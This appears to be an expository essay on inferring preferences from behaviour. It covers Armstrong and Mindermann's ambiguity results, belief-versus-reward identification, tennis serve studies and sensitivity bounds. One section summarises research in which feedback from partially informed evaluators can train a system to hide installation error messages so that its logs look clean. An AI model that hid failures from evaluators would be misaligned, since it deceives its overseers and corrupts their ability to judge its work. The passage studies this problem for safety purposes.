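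The planner in their one-line proof ignores the reward, so it is not of this form. No maximizer ignores the reward. If one action is worth 1 in every state and the others are worth 0, a maximizer takes that action after every signal, whatever they believe. So neither the proof nor the theorem carries over to an observer who is unsure only about the demonstrator's beliefs.

In the umbrella example, having the umbrella may be better or worse than not having it when it rains, and better or worse when it is dry, which makes four combinations. If having it is better in both kinds of weather, a maximizer always carries it, and if it is worse in both, a maximizer never does. The person in the record sometimes carries it and sometimes doesn't, so neither of those rewards fits, whatever the person believes. That leaves the ordinary preference and its reversal, in which the person would rather have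 the umbrella when it is dry and be without it when it rains.

The reversed preference fits if the person reads forecasts backwards. Start from the owner with a prior of 0.3 for rain, for whom getting wet is 7/6 as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Now reverse the reward, so that getting wet is a pleasure worth $L$ and carrying the umbrella on a dry day is a pleasure worth $C$, with $L=7C/6$ as before. Let the person take a forecast that favors rain by 4 to 1 as favoring dry weather by 4 to 1. In symbols, their observation model swaps the two states:

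$$\tilde O(z\mid\text{rain})=O(z\mid\text{dry}),\qquad \tilde O(z\mid\text{dry})=O(z\mid\text{rain}).$$

If their prior for rain is 12/19, or about 63%, then after the 4-to-1 forecast they think the chance of rain is only 30%, and they take the umbrella hoping to carry it on a dry day. After a 2-to-1 forecast they put the chance at 46% and are indifferent. So they switch at the same forecast as the original owner and act the same way on every morning in the record.

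Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the reversal requires beliefs that are less strange. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. In this situation the two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and Alice is rational in both cases.

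*Rational expectations*, the assumption that a person's beliefs equal the true probabilities, rules out the backward reader. Under this assumption, a forecast that favors rain makes the person think rain more likely, so if they respond by taking the umbrella, they must want it in the rain. If it rains on 30% of days, the 2-to-1 switch also fixes $L/C$ at 7/6. The weaker assumption that the person knows which way a forecast points also rules out the backward reader, but it doesn't fix $L/C$.

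Neither assumption helps an observer who also doesn't know whether the person is rational. The record also fits someone who has the reversed reward and perfectly accurate beliefs but always chooses the option that is worse for them. The same limit applies to Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice we could watch her play when she knows Bob's hand, but they add that interpreting her play already requires assuming a great deal about how people pursue what they want.

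With more than two options, behavior can sometimes rule out a reversed reward even if the observer knows nothing about the person's beliefs. Suppose that $L=C=1$ and that a raincoat gives a loss of 0.4 in any weather. A maximizer wears it when they think the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%. If the reward is reversed, the raincoat is worth 0.4, less than the expected 0.5 from tossing a coin between the umbrella and nothing, so a maximizer with the reversed reward would never wear it. But this excludes only the exact negative. Someone who likes to be without an umbrella in the rain and with one in the sun, and who values a raincoat at 0.6 in any weather, could still behave the same way.

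When the owner's only choice is whether to take the umbrella, the behavior is compatible with both a reward and its negative, which is all the proof of the regret bound requires. So even an assistant that is certain the owner is a perfect maximizer, and doubts only the owner's beliefs, can do no better than half the worst regret under that reward.

The observer also can't use behavior to check that the person is a maximizer. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) study systems that receive inputs and produce outputs, from thermostats to people. They interpret a system by attributing to it a goal and a belief about which environment it is in, and accept the interpretation if the system's behavior maximizes the chance of reaching the goal in that environment. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, although it may be trivial,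 and usually has many. Assuming that the person is a perfect maximizer with unknown beliefs still rules out some rewards for any given behavior, as with the umbrella. But if the goal is also unknown, no behavior could show that the assumption is false.

### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

The constant planner seems to merely restate the data, and scientists usually guard against such explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of each compatible pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs it in a given programming language.

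Given any compatible pair, applying its planner to its reward gives the policy. A few lines of code can then build the constant planner from the policy, and a few more can pair it with a reward of zero. A similar program builds the reward $r_\pi$ and pairs it with the greedy planner, which needs only a loop over the actions. Another reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward. If none of these conversions adds more than $c$ bits to the length of the program, Armstrong and Mindermann call the language *$c$-reasonable*.

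Proposition 7 follows because converting the simplest pair that fits the person's behavior into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most $c$ bits. All three are therefore within $c$ bits of the simplest explanation. Proposition 8 covers the negated pair. Reversing both signs adds at most $c$ bits, and reversing them again restores the original pair, so an explanation and its negative can't differ in length by more than $c$ bits.

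Armstrong and Mindermann prove both propositions for $c$-reasonable languages. They argue, but do not prove, that ordinary languages are reasonable with a small $c$. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is written as the single symbol 0 and every other pair is enormously long, and no settled definition excludes such languages.

The propositions also don't establish how simple the correct pair is. If it were the simplest, the degenerate pairs would be only slightly more complex. Conjecture 9 in the paper is that any pair that matches human judgments about rationality is far from the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with qualitative arguments. A correct account has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger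 for chocolate than for wine. Someone who knows about this bias still can't say how strong it is for a given person and product. People also disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about a well-known puzzle in decision theory after hearing an argument for the other answer. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behavior, without finding one.

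Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't disadvantage the constant planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could get around this by using the constant planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the other half. In his introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an earlier version of the argument, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He finds it suggestive for the complexity penalties that machine learning engineers use, but notes that it doesn't clearly extend to them.

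Simplicity is no more reliable when the observer doubts the demonstrator's beliefs but not their rationality. Assuming rationality rules out the constant planner and the person who always picks the worst action. But it doesn't rule out the greedy pair, which describes a maximizer who knows everything and wants exactly these actions, and that description is still very short once the policy is given. The observer can exclude it by requiring the umbrella owner's reward to depend only on the weather and the umbrella, since a reward for following the 2-to-1 rule would also have to depend on the forecast. This requirement is sensible, but it is an assumption about what people care about, and it doesn't make simplicity any better at choosing among the remaining explanations. An owner who reads forecasts backwards takes only a few extra lines to describe. Of the two umbrella owners with ordinary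 preferences, the one with a prior of 1/2 and $L=C/2$ is probably shorter to describe than the one with a prior of 3/10 and $L=7C/6$, even if it really rains on 30% of days and the longer description is correct.

### The information argument

In a later post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong gives a shorter version of the argument. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behavior does, even if "behavior" means everything they would do in any situation. An observer therefore needs extra information to infer the biases and preferences, and this comes from what Armstrong calls *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about what counts as a reward or a mistake, and observing behavior cannot supply them.

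A commenter under the post asks whether behavior is really this ambiguous, given how much information it contains. The reply is that "humans are always fully rational" explains everything people do and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. But it leaves out the biases the observer wanted to learn about.

The argument needs one more step before it says anything about simplicity. Let $B$ be the person's true bias function, which records how much value they lose in each situation through their own mistakes. A short program can compute both the policy and $B$ from the correct pair, so, writing $K$ for complexity,

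$$K(\pi,B)\ \le\ K(f,r)+\text{a small constant}.$$

The correct pair therefore needs about as many bits as the policy and the biases together, or more. Whether that is much more than the policy alone depends on how hard it is to compute the biases from the policy. Even when the policy doesn't determine the biases, specifying them may take only a few extra bits. For example, the umbrella record doesn't show whether the owner overestimates the chance of rain, but a few extra bits would be enough to specify which. For Conjecture 9 to hold, all of a person's biases together must take a great many extra bits, and no short rule can generate them from behavior. The variation in people's judgments makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because people may disagree about a simple rule.

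### Could simplicity be enough after all?

The arguments for Conjecture 9 mostly show that the correct pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the alternatives. A person's behavior is complex too. Suppose the brain works by applying something like a planner to something like a reward. Then the shortest program for the behavior might do the same, and any degenerate pair would have to include that program to produce the policy, plus a few lines of code to wrap it. The correct pair would be the simplest, and Propositions 7 and 8 would still be true.

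A few extra lines can also matter, even between explanations of "comparable complexity." Observers who favor simplicity usually halve an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit, so a 10-bit gap makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as another. If $c$ is 10, both propositions allow a gap that large, and it could favor the correct pair.

One can construct degenerate pairs in physics the same way, by replacing the ordinary laws and initial state of the universe with an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that ever happens. This explanation is also only slightly longer than the simplest one. Few physicists would conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws, so the short conversions can't be the whole argument.

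These objections leave Conjecture 9 in doubt but don't disprove it. The comparison with physics also has a weakness. Physicists mostly want to predict what will happen, including in experiments they haven't run, and a policy that covers every situation already predicts what a person will do. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong contrasts his aim with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats people as having beliefs and goals in order to predict their behavior. Armstrong attributes preferences in order to satisfy them, so a wrong attribution can do harm even if it causes no wrong predictions.

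Even the shortest program for someone's behavior would not show which part is the reward. Armstrong gives the complete algorithm of a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses another button until the outsider presses it again. We still can't tell what the machine wants. It may want to press the first button, with the switch acting as a kind of brain surgery. It may want to press the second, with the switch setting it free. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. Looking inside can help in other cases. If Alice's program in a poker game estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she seems to want the money. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest, and a brain doesn't have named variables.

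### Normative assumptions that people share

People understand each other rather well in everyday life, which is evidence against this pessimism. A commenter on Armstrong's post says that relationships, markets and even walking down the street depend on this ability. Another replies that it works because people mostly deal with others like themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Because their theorem also applies to human observers, they conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observing behavior.

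This answer fits the theorem but also makes it less alarming. If nearly everyone makes the same assumptions, a learning system could copy them, although people could share a mistake. The post on the information argument suggests that a system which already understood human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. Asked whether that would produce the right assumptions, Armstrong says it wouldn't, but that it would come much closer than other approaches and that people might refine it.

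One commenter on Armstrong's post thinks an observer needs only a few obvious assumptions to infer a person's reward from behavior. He gives the example of going to the kitchen, picking up a knife, and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. An observer who assumes he wasn't trying to fail can rule out every reward that favors the stabbing, and more examples would rule out more rewards. Armstrong agrees that any particular bad reward is easy to rule out, but he expects a huge number of others to remain, many of them simpler than the right one, so that an observer who keeps adding examples will end up specifying the right reward by hand. The commenter doubts this, and neither gives a count. Another proposal in the same discussion is to look for a simple reward that the person is good at achieving, but its proposer concedes that this tends to pick out things people pursue only as a means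 to something else.

Another suggestion in the discussion is that simplicity might be enough if "compatible" meant something stricter than producing the right actions. An observer could, for example, require an explanation to agree with what people say about themselves, such as "I wish I exercised more". This would rule out the explanation that a person wants exactly what they do. But saying something is also an action, and the constant planner produces it along with the person's other actions. The statement is evidence about wants only if the observer assumes, as most would for exercise, that people usually mean what they say and know what they want.

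More recent work studies what an observer gains from particular assumptions about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of films. Suppose the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks toward zero. The observer can then learn which choice is best by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the viewer chose last and 0 to everything else. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's $r_\pi$, and it is good enough for recommending a film. But the paper proves that no method can guarantee that its average error about the size of the rewards will shrink toward zero.

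Under the stronger assumption that the viewer chooses by softmax with a known noise scale, and that their own estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, the frequencies of their choices also reveal how much better one film is than another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error in this case for an observer who also knows the sum of the rewards. As with the umbrella owners' priors, the accuracy of the estimated differences depends on how well softmax describes the noise.

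## Fixing the beliefs to infer the reward, or the reward to infer the beliefs

Most researchers who infer rewards from behavior assume they know what the demonstrator believes and how the demonstrator chooses, which leaves the reward as the only unknown. A few instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Both approaches usually need further restrictions to reach a single answer, and any error in the assumptions carries over to the inference.

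### Assuming that beliefs are accurate

Economists who estimate rewards from repeated choices, a field called *dynamic discrete choice*, often assume rational expectations. They record how often each action leads to each next state and treat those frequencies as the demonstrator's beliefs. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes full information, meaning that the demonstrator knows the current state and the true probabilities of each action's possible next states.

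In the problem with 3 states and 2 actions, assuming rational expectations gives the observer the 12 unknown beliefs. Even if the observer also knows the discount factor, 6 rewards remain unknown, and the behavior provides only 3 choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe two ways to close this gap, which they trace to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and several earlier papers. The observer can assume that the reward follows a known formula with a few parameters or, in each state, pick an *anchor action* whose reward is already known. For example, staying at home might be worth 0.

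Anchors work because they fix the long-run value of each state, which the behavior alone leaves free. Let $V(s)$ be that value for a softmax demonstrator with a noise scale of 1, and let $a_s$ be the anchor in state $s$. The value of any action is $V(s)+\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. Applied to the anchor, this gives

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\ln\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

Each state has one such equation and one unknown value, so the observer can solve for all the values at once. Applying the same equation to any other action then gives that action's reward.

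A wrong anchor gives a wrong reward that still fits the behavior perfectly. Suppose the walker sets out for the café on 80% of evenings and knows that it is open half the time. When the walker finds it open, they leave without a drink 1% of the time. The observer assumes that staying in, leaving an open café without a drink and turning back from a closed one are each worth 0. Ignoring discounting within an evening, finding the café open is then worth $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6, so the walk must have a reward of about $-0.9$.

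But if turning back from a closed café is a disappointment worth −2, the walk must be slightly pleasant, worth about 0.1. The record favors neither account, because a walker who finds the café closed has no choice to make. If the café starts opening only one evening in ten and the walker knows it, the observer with the wrong anchor predicts that the walker will set out on 39% of evenings instead of the correct 22%.

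Wrong beliefs cause the same kind of error. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, but the umbrella owner who switches at 2 to 1 thinks it rains on 50%, so that $L=C/2$. An observer who assumes rational expectations gets $L=7C/6$ instead, which overstates the owner's dislike of getting wet by a factor of

$$\frac{0.5/0.5}{0.3/0.7}=\frac73 .$$

In problems like this one, the factor is the odds the demonstrator believes divided by the true odds. It can be much larger for rare events. Someone who thinks a one-in-a-thousand accident has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening will seem to dread it about ten times as much as they really do.

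The owner would carry the umbrella less often after seeing accurate rainfall statistics. The observer's model also gets this wrong, because it predicts no change.

An observer who assumes the reward can make the opposite error. If the observer wrongly assumes that $L=C$, they will infer a prior of 1/3 from the switch at 2 to 1. They will then conclude that the owner, who overestimates rain by 20 percentage points, has nearly accurate beliefs.

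### Assuming the reward: where tennis players serve

Sport is a promising place to infer beliefs because the rules define winning and professionals have strong reasons to want to win. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies whether professionals serve to the receiver's left, right or body. It assumes that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The unknowns are the server's beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does.

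Their data come from the Match Charting Project, an online database whose contributors record professional matches shot by shot. The main analysis uses only matches on hard courts. It distinguishes 324 situations by the score and by where the server aimed the two previous first serves, since repeating a direction may help the server or the receiver. An unrestricted model would need 4,536 parameters for each pair of players. Anderson and colleagues chose one with 44, of which 12 describe the server's choices and 32 the actual chances of success.

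Knowing the reward is not enough to identify the beliefs. In each situation the server has six beliefs, two for each direction, but the record contains only three choice frequencies, and only two of those are independent because they must add up to 1. Rawat and Rust (Rust also worked on the tennis study) say that identifying the beliefs depends on both knowing the reward and restricting the beliefs to a formula with fewer parameters. They consider both assumptions reasonable.

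A server who mixes directions optimally must have the same chance of winning the game with each direction. Otherwise, the server could gain by using the best direction more often. Anderson and colleagues reject this equality for most of the elite players they study, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. They calculate that the best choice of directions would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. Such large gains are possible because the scoring system turns a small advantage on each point into a larger one over a game. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games. But the calculation assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adapt, and Anderson and colleagues don't advise playing this way, because receivers would eventually learn the pattern.

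These missed gains could come from mistaken beliefs or from poor planning. To find out which, Anderson and colleagues fit three models, in which the server maximizes the chance of winning the whole game, considers only the current point, or considers only the current serve. The current-serve model usually fails because players aim first and second serves differently. The whole-game model almost always fails too, because it implies that players are far too pessimistic about their chances. The current-point model usually fits best, and the players' choices are close to optimal given the beliefs it implies. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the missed gains is mistaken beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses.

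This is some of the best evidence that an observer can infer beliefs from behavior, but the same serves imply different beliefs under each of the three planners. Rejecting the farsighted planner because it implies too much pessimism makes sense only if players' beliefs are at least roughly accurate, which is a weak form of rational expectations. That is plausible for people who have hit thousands of serves, but an observer can't establish it from the serves alone.

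Economists also disagree about whether there are mistakes to explain. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examines nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches and finds that men's win rates match the theory of optimal mixing very closely, and women's somewhat less closely. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result to including serves at the body, treating the service game as a whole and allowing for the effects of previous serves. Their method can detect patterns that don't show up in average win rates, but it relies more on having the right model of the game.

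The assumed reward is also open to question. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses data from the same project to study how much risk servers take. A risky serve wins more points outright but misses more often, and earlier research found that players don't balance this risk optimally. Dupuy assumes that players are perfect maximizers and treats what another observer might call a mistake as a taste. In this model, a point won in a rally can be worth more or less to a player than one won by the serve alone.

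Suppose a tennis player can hit a risky second serve that lands in 80% of the time and wins 62% of the points when it does, so it wins 49.6% of points overall. A safe serve lands in 95% of the time and wins half of those points, or 47.5% overall. The player chooses the safe serve. They may think the risky serve lands in only 75% of the time, in which case it would win 46.5% of points. Or they may know the odds and enjoy rallies. If the risky serve wins 20% of points outright and the safe one 10%, the choice makes sense for a player who values winning a rally at least 27% more than winning with the serve alone.

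Dupuy infers a positive taste for rallies in 119 of 151 players, and the estimate is statistically significant for 76 of them. Dupuy calculates that without this taste, a player would win 0.4 percentage points more of the points on their own serve, worth about \$33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open. As support, Dupuy cites players who talk about enjoyment and notes that top players spend around 90% of their practice on baseline rallies. This makes it believable that players like rallies, but not that they give up points and money to have more of them. They might also practice rallies this much because rallies are hard.

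Dupuy studies risk and Anderson and colleagues study direction, so both could be right. But a server who likes rallies might also avoid a direction that wins many points outright. An observer who assumed that only winning mattered would mistake this preference for pessimism about that direction.

### Knowing the beliefs and still missing the reward

Even when an observer knows a person's beliefs exactly, the reward can be ambiguous in a further way if the person judges an AI system's work without seeing all of it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method for training chatbots, people act as the demonstrators by comparing examples of an AI system's behavior, and developers train the system to maximize a reward inferred from those comparisons. A user may, for instance, rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it found.

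Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only a log $o$ of what the system did. Let $G(x)$ be the total reward, or *return*, of a possible course of events $x$, and let $B(x\mid o)$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to $x$ after reading the log. The evaluator judges the log by its expected return,

$$(BG)(o)=\sum_x B(x\mid o)\,G(x),$$

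and chooses between two logs by softmax. If the noise scale is known, unlimited comparisons reveal the difference in expected return between any two logs, and nothing else. If the evaluator saw everything, that would determine the return of every course of events up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect what the system should do.

Theorem 5.2 in the paper describes what remains ambiguous when the evaluator sees less. A return function $\tilde G$ fits all the comparisons exactly when

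$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ satisfies two conditions. It must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs after every log ($BG'=0$), and some reward function on states must be able to produce it. If only $G'=0$ meets both conditions, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant.

Suppose a system can install some software normally or with a command that hides error messages. If the installation succeeds, the two logs are identical. An evaluator who sees that log thinks there is a 90% chance that the system installed the software normally and a 10% chance that it hid errors. The observer can learn only the average $0.9\,G_1+0.1\,G_2$, where $G_1$ is the value of a normal installation and $G_2$ is the value of one with hidden errors. If the average is 5, the two values could both be 5, but they could also be 6 and −4, or 0 and 50. A system trained on the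 last pair would hide errors whenever it could, even if the developers had modeled the evaluator's beliefs correctly.

Lang and colleagues test whether modeling the beliefs helps, using two simulated installation tasks and an artificial evaluator whose beliefs they know. In one task, the system can install the CUDA package, install it while hiding errors, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the system may have skipped it or hidden a failed attempt. In the other, the system can install the NumPy package with default logs that report only errors, install it with long logs that the evaluator dislikes, or skip it. Lang and colleagues try each task with two evaluator beliefs, for four cases in total.

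A standard method, which assumes that the evaluator sees everything, fails in all four cases. When the evaluator mostly trusts that a silent log means NumPy is installed, the system skips the installation. When the evaluator is suspicious, the system produces long logs to prove it did the work. In both of these cases, modeling the evaluator's beliefs leads to the best action, which is to install NumPy with default logging. It also leads to the best action in one of the two CUDA cases, but in the other the system still hides errors.

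Modeling the beliefs succeeds in three cases out of four, but the theory guarantees only the two NumPy successes. In the CUDA task, some ambiguity remains whatever the evaluator believes, and Lang and colleagues attribute their one success there to luck. They also construct an example where some return functions fit the comparisons but lead to worse behavior than ignoring the evaluator's limited view would. Modeling beliefs correctly removes one source of error, but developers still need a safe way to choose among the rewards that fit the comparisons.

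An evaluator's beliefs are also hard to know outside a simulation. People believe different things after reading the same log, and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling only what people expect about the features they care about. Another option is to combine judgments based on partial logs, which are easy to collect, with harder-to-collect judgments from people who see everything.

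### How much a small error in the assumed beliefs matters

An observer who assumes beliefs will always get them at least slightly wrong. For evaluators, Lang and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.4 that this need not be serious. If the comparisons would determine the return given the correct beliefs, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return. The constant of proportionality depends on the beliefs and can be large.

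Suppose two outcomes are worth 10 and 0, and a third, which the evaluator always recognizes, is also worth 0. After one log, the evaluator thinks the first outcome is 90% likely and the second 10% likely. After another log, these probabilities are reversed. An observer who assumes the evaluator gives the first outcome probabilities of 88% and 12% after the two logs infers returns of about 10.3 and −0.3. If the logs are less informative and the true probabilities are 55% and 45%, an observer who assumes 53% and 47% is also off by two percentage points, but infers returns of about 13.3 and −3.3. If the evaluator's beliefs were identical after both logs, the observer could learn only an average of the two returns, as with the hidden error messages.

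Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask the same question about demonstrators who act over many steps. They first show that if actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the person, there is a true policy extremely close to the model for which the inferred reward is badly wrong. Its squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. But that policy is contrived, because it differs from the model through sudden changes at exactly the actions the observer recorded.

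Their second result excludes such cases by assuming that both the true policy and the model are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla attractive again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\times(\text{average divergence between the true and assumed policies}),$$

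where $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the observer is wrong only about what the demonstrator believes will follow each action, this divergence is itself at most proportional to the error in those beliefs.

The guarantee can be very loose. With 4 actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the divergence is 800 times the error in beliefs. Shifting one percentage point of probability from one state to another counts as an error of 0.02, which gives a bound of 16. A model could give the demonstrator's usual action a chance of about one in nine million and still stay within that bound.

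The experiments in the paper are more reassuring than the bound. In simulated grids, Hong and colleagues had demonstrators underestimate how often their moves would go astray, and the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the divergence between policies. They also recorded 10 people trying to land a spacecraft in a game. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity, and the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the assumed model got closer to how they really played. In each test, though, the observer had to infer only one number, such as the position of the pad or the value of a goal. Hong and colleagues also assume that the true reward is identifiable, so they don't address the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues found.

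Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion because they require a stronger guarantee. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines a model of the demonstrator as robust to an error if an observer using the model will still infer a reward equivalent to the true one, whatever that reward is. In a later paper, they allow the inferred reward to be slightly wrong, but still prove that none of the standard models is robust to even a tiny error in the assumed transition probabilities. The inferred reward can be nearly unrelated to the true one.

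The café example shows how this can happen. Suppose that staying in is worth 0 and a walker thinks the café is open on 50% of evenings, when it is really open on 51%. One walker gains 1 from going out whether the café is open or closed. Another loses 999 if it is open, perhaps because they want to avoid someone who works there, and gains 1,001 if it is closed. Both expect to gain 1 from going out, so both go out. At the true odds, going out is still worth 1 to the first walker, but it is worth −19 to the second. An observer who assumes that the walker knows the true odds will conclude that going out is better than staying in, which is false for the second walker.

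The example depends on large gains and losses that almost cancel. If no outcome of the walk were worth more than 10 or less than −10, an error of one percentage point could change the value of going out by at most 0.2. Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards in this way. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards after removing differences of scale, so they count a reversed preference as a large error even if the person has little at stake. Their result is about what an observer can guarantee for every possible reward, so it doesn't imply that a typical small error does much harm.

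Hong and colleagues also bound the damage from a slightly wrong discount factor, while Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee can hold for every reward. This matters in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. A wrong noise scale is much less harmful. If the observer is right about the beliefs and everything else about a softmax demonstrator, the error only rescales the inferred reward.

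Small errors in the assumed beliefs are harmless when inferring the umbrella owner's rewards, because the observer has only one ratio to infer, and mistaking a prior of 31% for one of 30% changes it by about 5%. But an observer who must infer rewards for thousands of states can't easily check whether large gains and losses nearly cancel, or whether log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

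## Collecting data that separate preferences from beliefs

An observer who doesn't want to assume what a demonstrator believes can watch them in a new environment, sell them information, offer them bets or ask them questions. Recording more of the same choices won't help. Each of these methods replaces an assumption about the demonstrator's beliefs with another assumption that may be easier to defend. The observer must still know how the demonstrator turns beliefs and rewards into choices, because otherwise a constant planner, whose choices don't depend on either, would fit the new data as easily as the old.

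### Watching the demonstrator in a second environment

New environments are often the easiest source of data, because opening hours, prices and routes change without the observer's help. Even when a softmax demonstrator's beliefs are known, behavior in a single environment is consistent with any long-run values for the states. Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment can determine these values. The demonstrator, or someone else with the same reward, must face the same states and actions there, but with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor.

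Let $V$ be the long-run values in the first environment, and mark everything that belongs to the second with a tilde. Each environment gives its own formula for the reward of an action. The two formulas must agree, so

$$\sigma\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\tilde V(s')-V(s)+\tilde V(s).$$

The observer knows everything except the two long-run values of each state, and has one equation for each pair of state and action. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equations leave only a constant undetermined. Their Theorem 2 shows that the observer then either learns the reward up to a constant, which affects no choice, or finds that no single reward fits both policies. Amin and Singh needed many carefully chosen environments because a perfect maximizer reveals only which action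 is best, whereas a softmax demonstrator's choice frequencies also reveal how much better it is than the others.

The walker who is disappointed to find the café closed goes out on 80% of evenings when it opens half the time, but on only 22% when it opens one evening in ten. An observer who assumed that a closed café was worth 0 predicted 39% for the second case, but can correct that assumption after seeing the 22%. The logarithm of the odds of going out falls from 1.39 to −1.26 as the chance of finding the café open falls by 0.4, so finding it open must be worth 2.64/0.4, or about 6.6, more than finding it closed. If an open café is worth 4.6, a closed one is worth −2.

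The 4.6 still depends on the assumption that leaving an open café without a drink is worth 0. In both environments the walk always ends at the café's door, so the observer can't tell how much of the reward comes from walking and how much from arriving. These two environments are therefore not value-distinguishing. A third environment, in which a flooded road sometimes forces the walker to turn back, would separate the reward for walking from the reward for arriving.

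The environments also need to be very different. If the café had opened on 45% of evenings instead of 10%, the walker would have gone out on 74% of evenings. An observer who overestimated the 74% by one percentage point would put the difference in reward between an open and a closed café at 5.5 instead of 6.6. The same error in the 22% for the café that opens on 10% of evenings would give 6.5. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

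A deadline can take the place of a second environment. The last choice before a task ends depends only on the immediate reward and the value of the final state, while earlier choices also depend on what comes later. Kim and colleagues used this difference in 2021 to identify rewards in environments without randomness, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with randomness. The method works only if the observer knows the value of each final state, the reward doesn't change over time, and the actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

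All of these results assume that the demonstrator knows how each environment works. Cao and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from the record and assume the demonstrator planned with them. Suppose the café now opens on one evening in ten, but the walker thinks it opens on three in ten. The walker then goes out on about 52% of evenings instead of 22%. The observer concludes that an open café is worth only 3.3 more than a closed one, and that a closed café is worth 1.3, which is better than an evening at home.

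Observing the walker in more environments may not expose this mistake. If the walker's beliefs are correct, the logarithm of the ratio changes in a straight line with the café's opening rate, so a bend in the line would show that something is wrong. But a walker whose beliefs always move only halfway from the old rate of 50% to the new one also produces a straight line, with half the slope. The observer's best protection is to give the walker several months to get used to the new hours.

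### Using signals of known accuracy

Knowing how accurate the forecasts are doesn't separate the prior from the reward. The umbrella owners with priors of 0.3 and 0.5 both read every forecast correctly and still act alike. Knowing the accuracy only rules out owners who misread forecasts, such as the one who thinks forecasters exaggerate rain, and only if the owner knows the accuracy too.

The observer can learn more from how often each forecast appears. Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather. An owner with prior $p$ expects it to announce rain with probability

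$$0.8\,p+0.2\,(1-p),$$

which is 38% for a prior of 0.3 and 50% for a prior of 0.5. If the observer counts 38% and assumes that the owner expects this, the prior must be 0.3, and the switch at 2 to 1 then gives $L=7C/6$.

An owner who knows the forecast's accuracy and expects the right frequency of rain forecasts also knows how often it rains. The observer is therefore assuming rational expectations again, although this is easier to believe of someone who reads the forecast every day. Over a year, an owner with a prior of 0.5 expects about 183 forecasts of rain. If it rains on 30% of days, they get about 139 and may notice the difference. They might then lower their prior, or they might decide that the forecaster misses a lot of rain.

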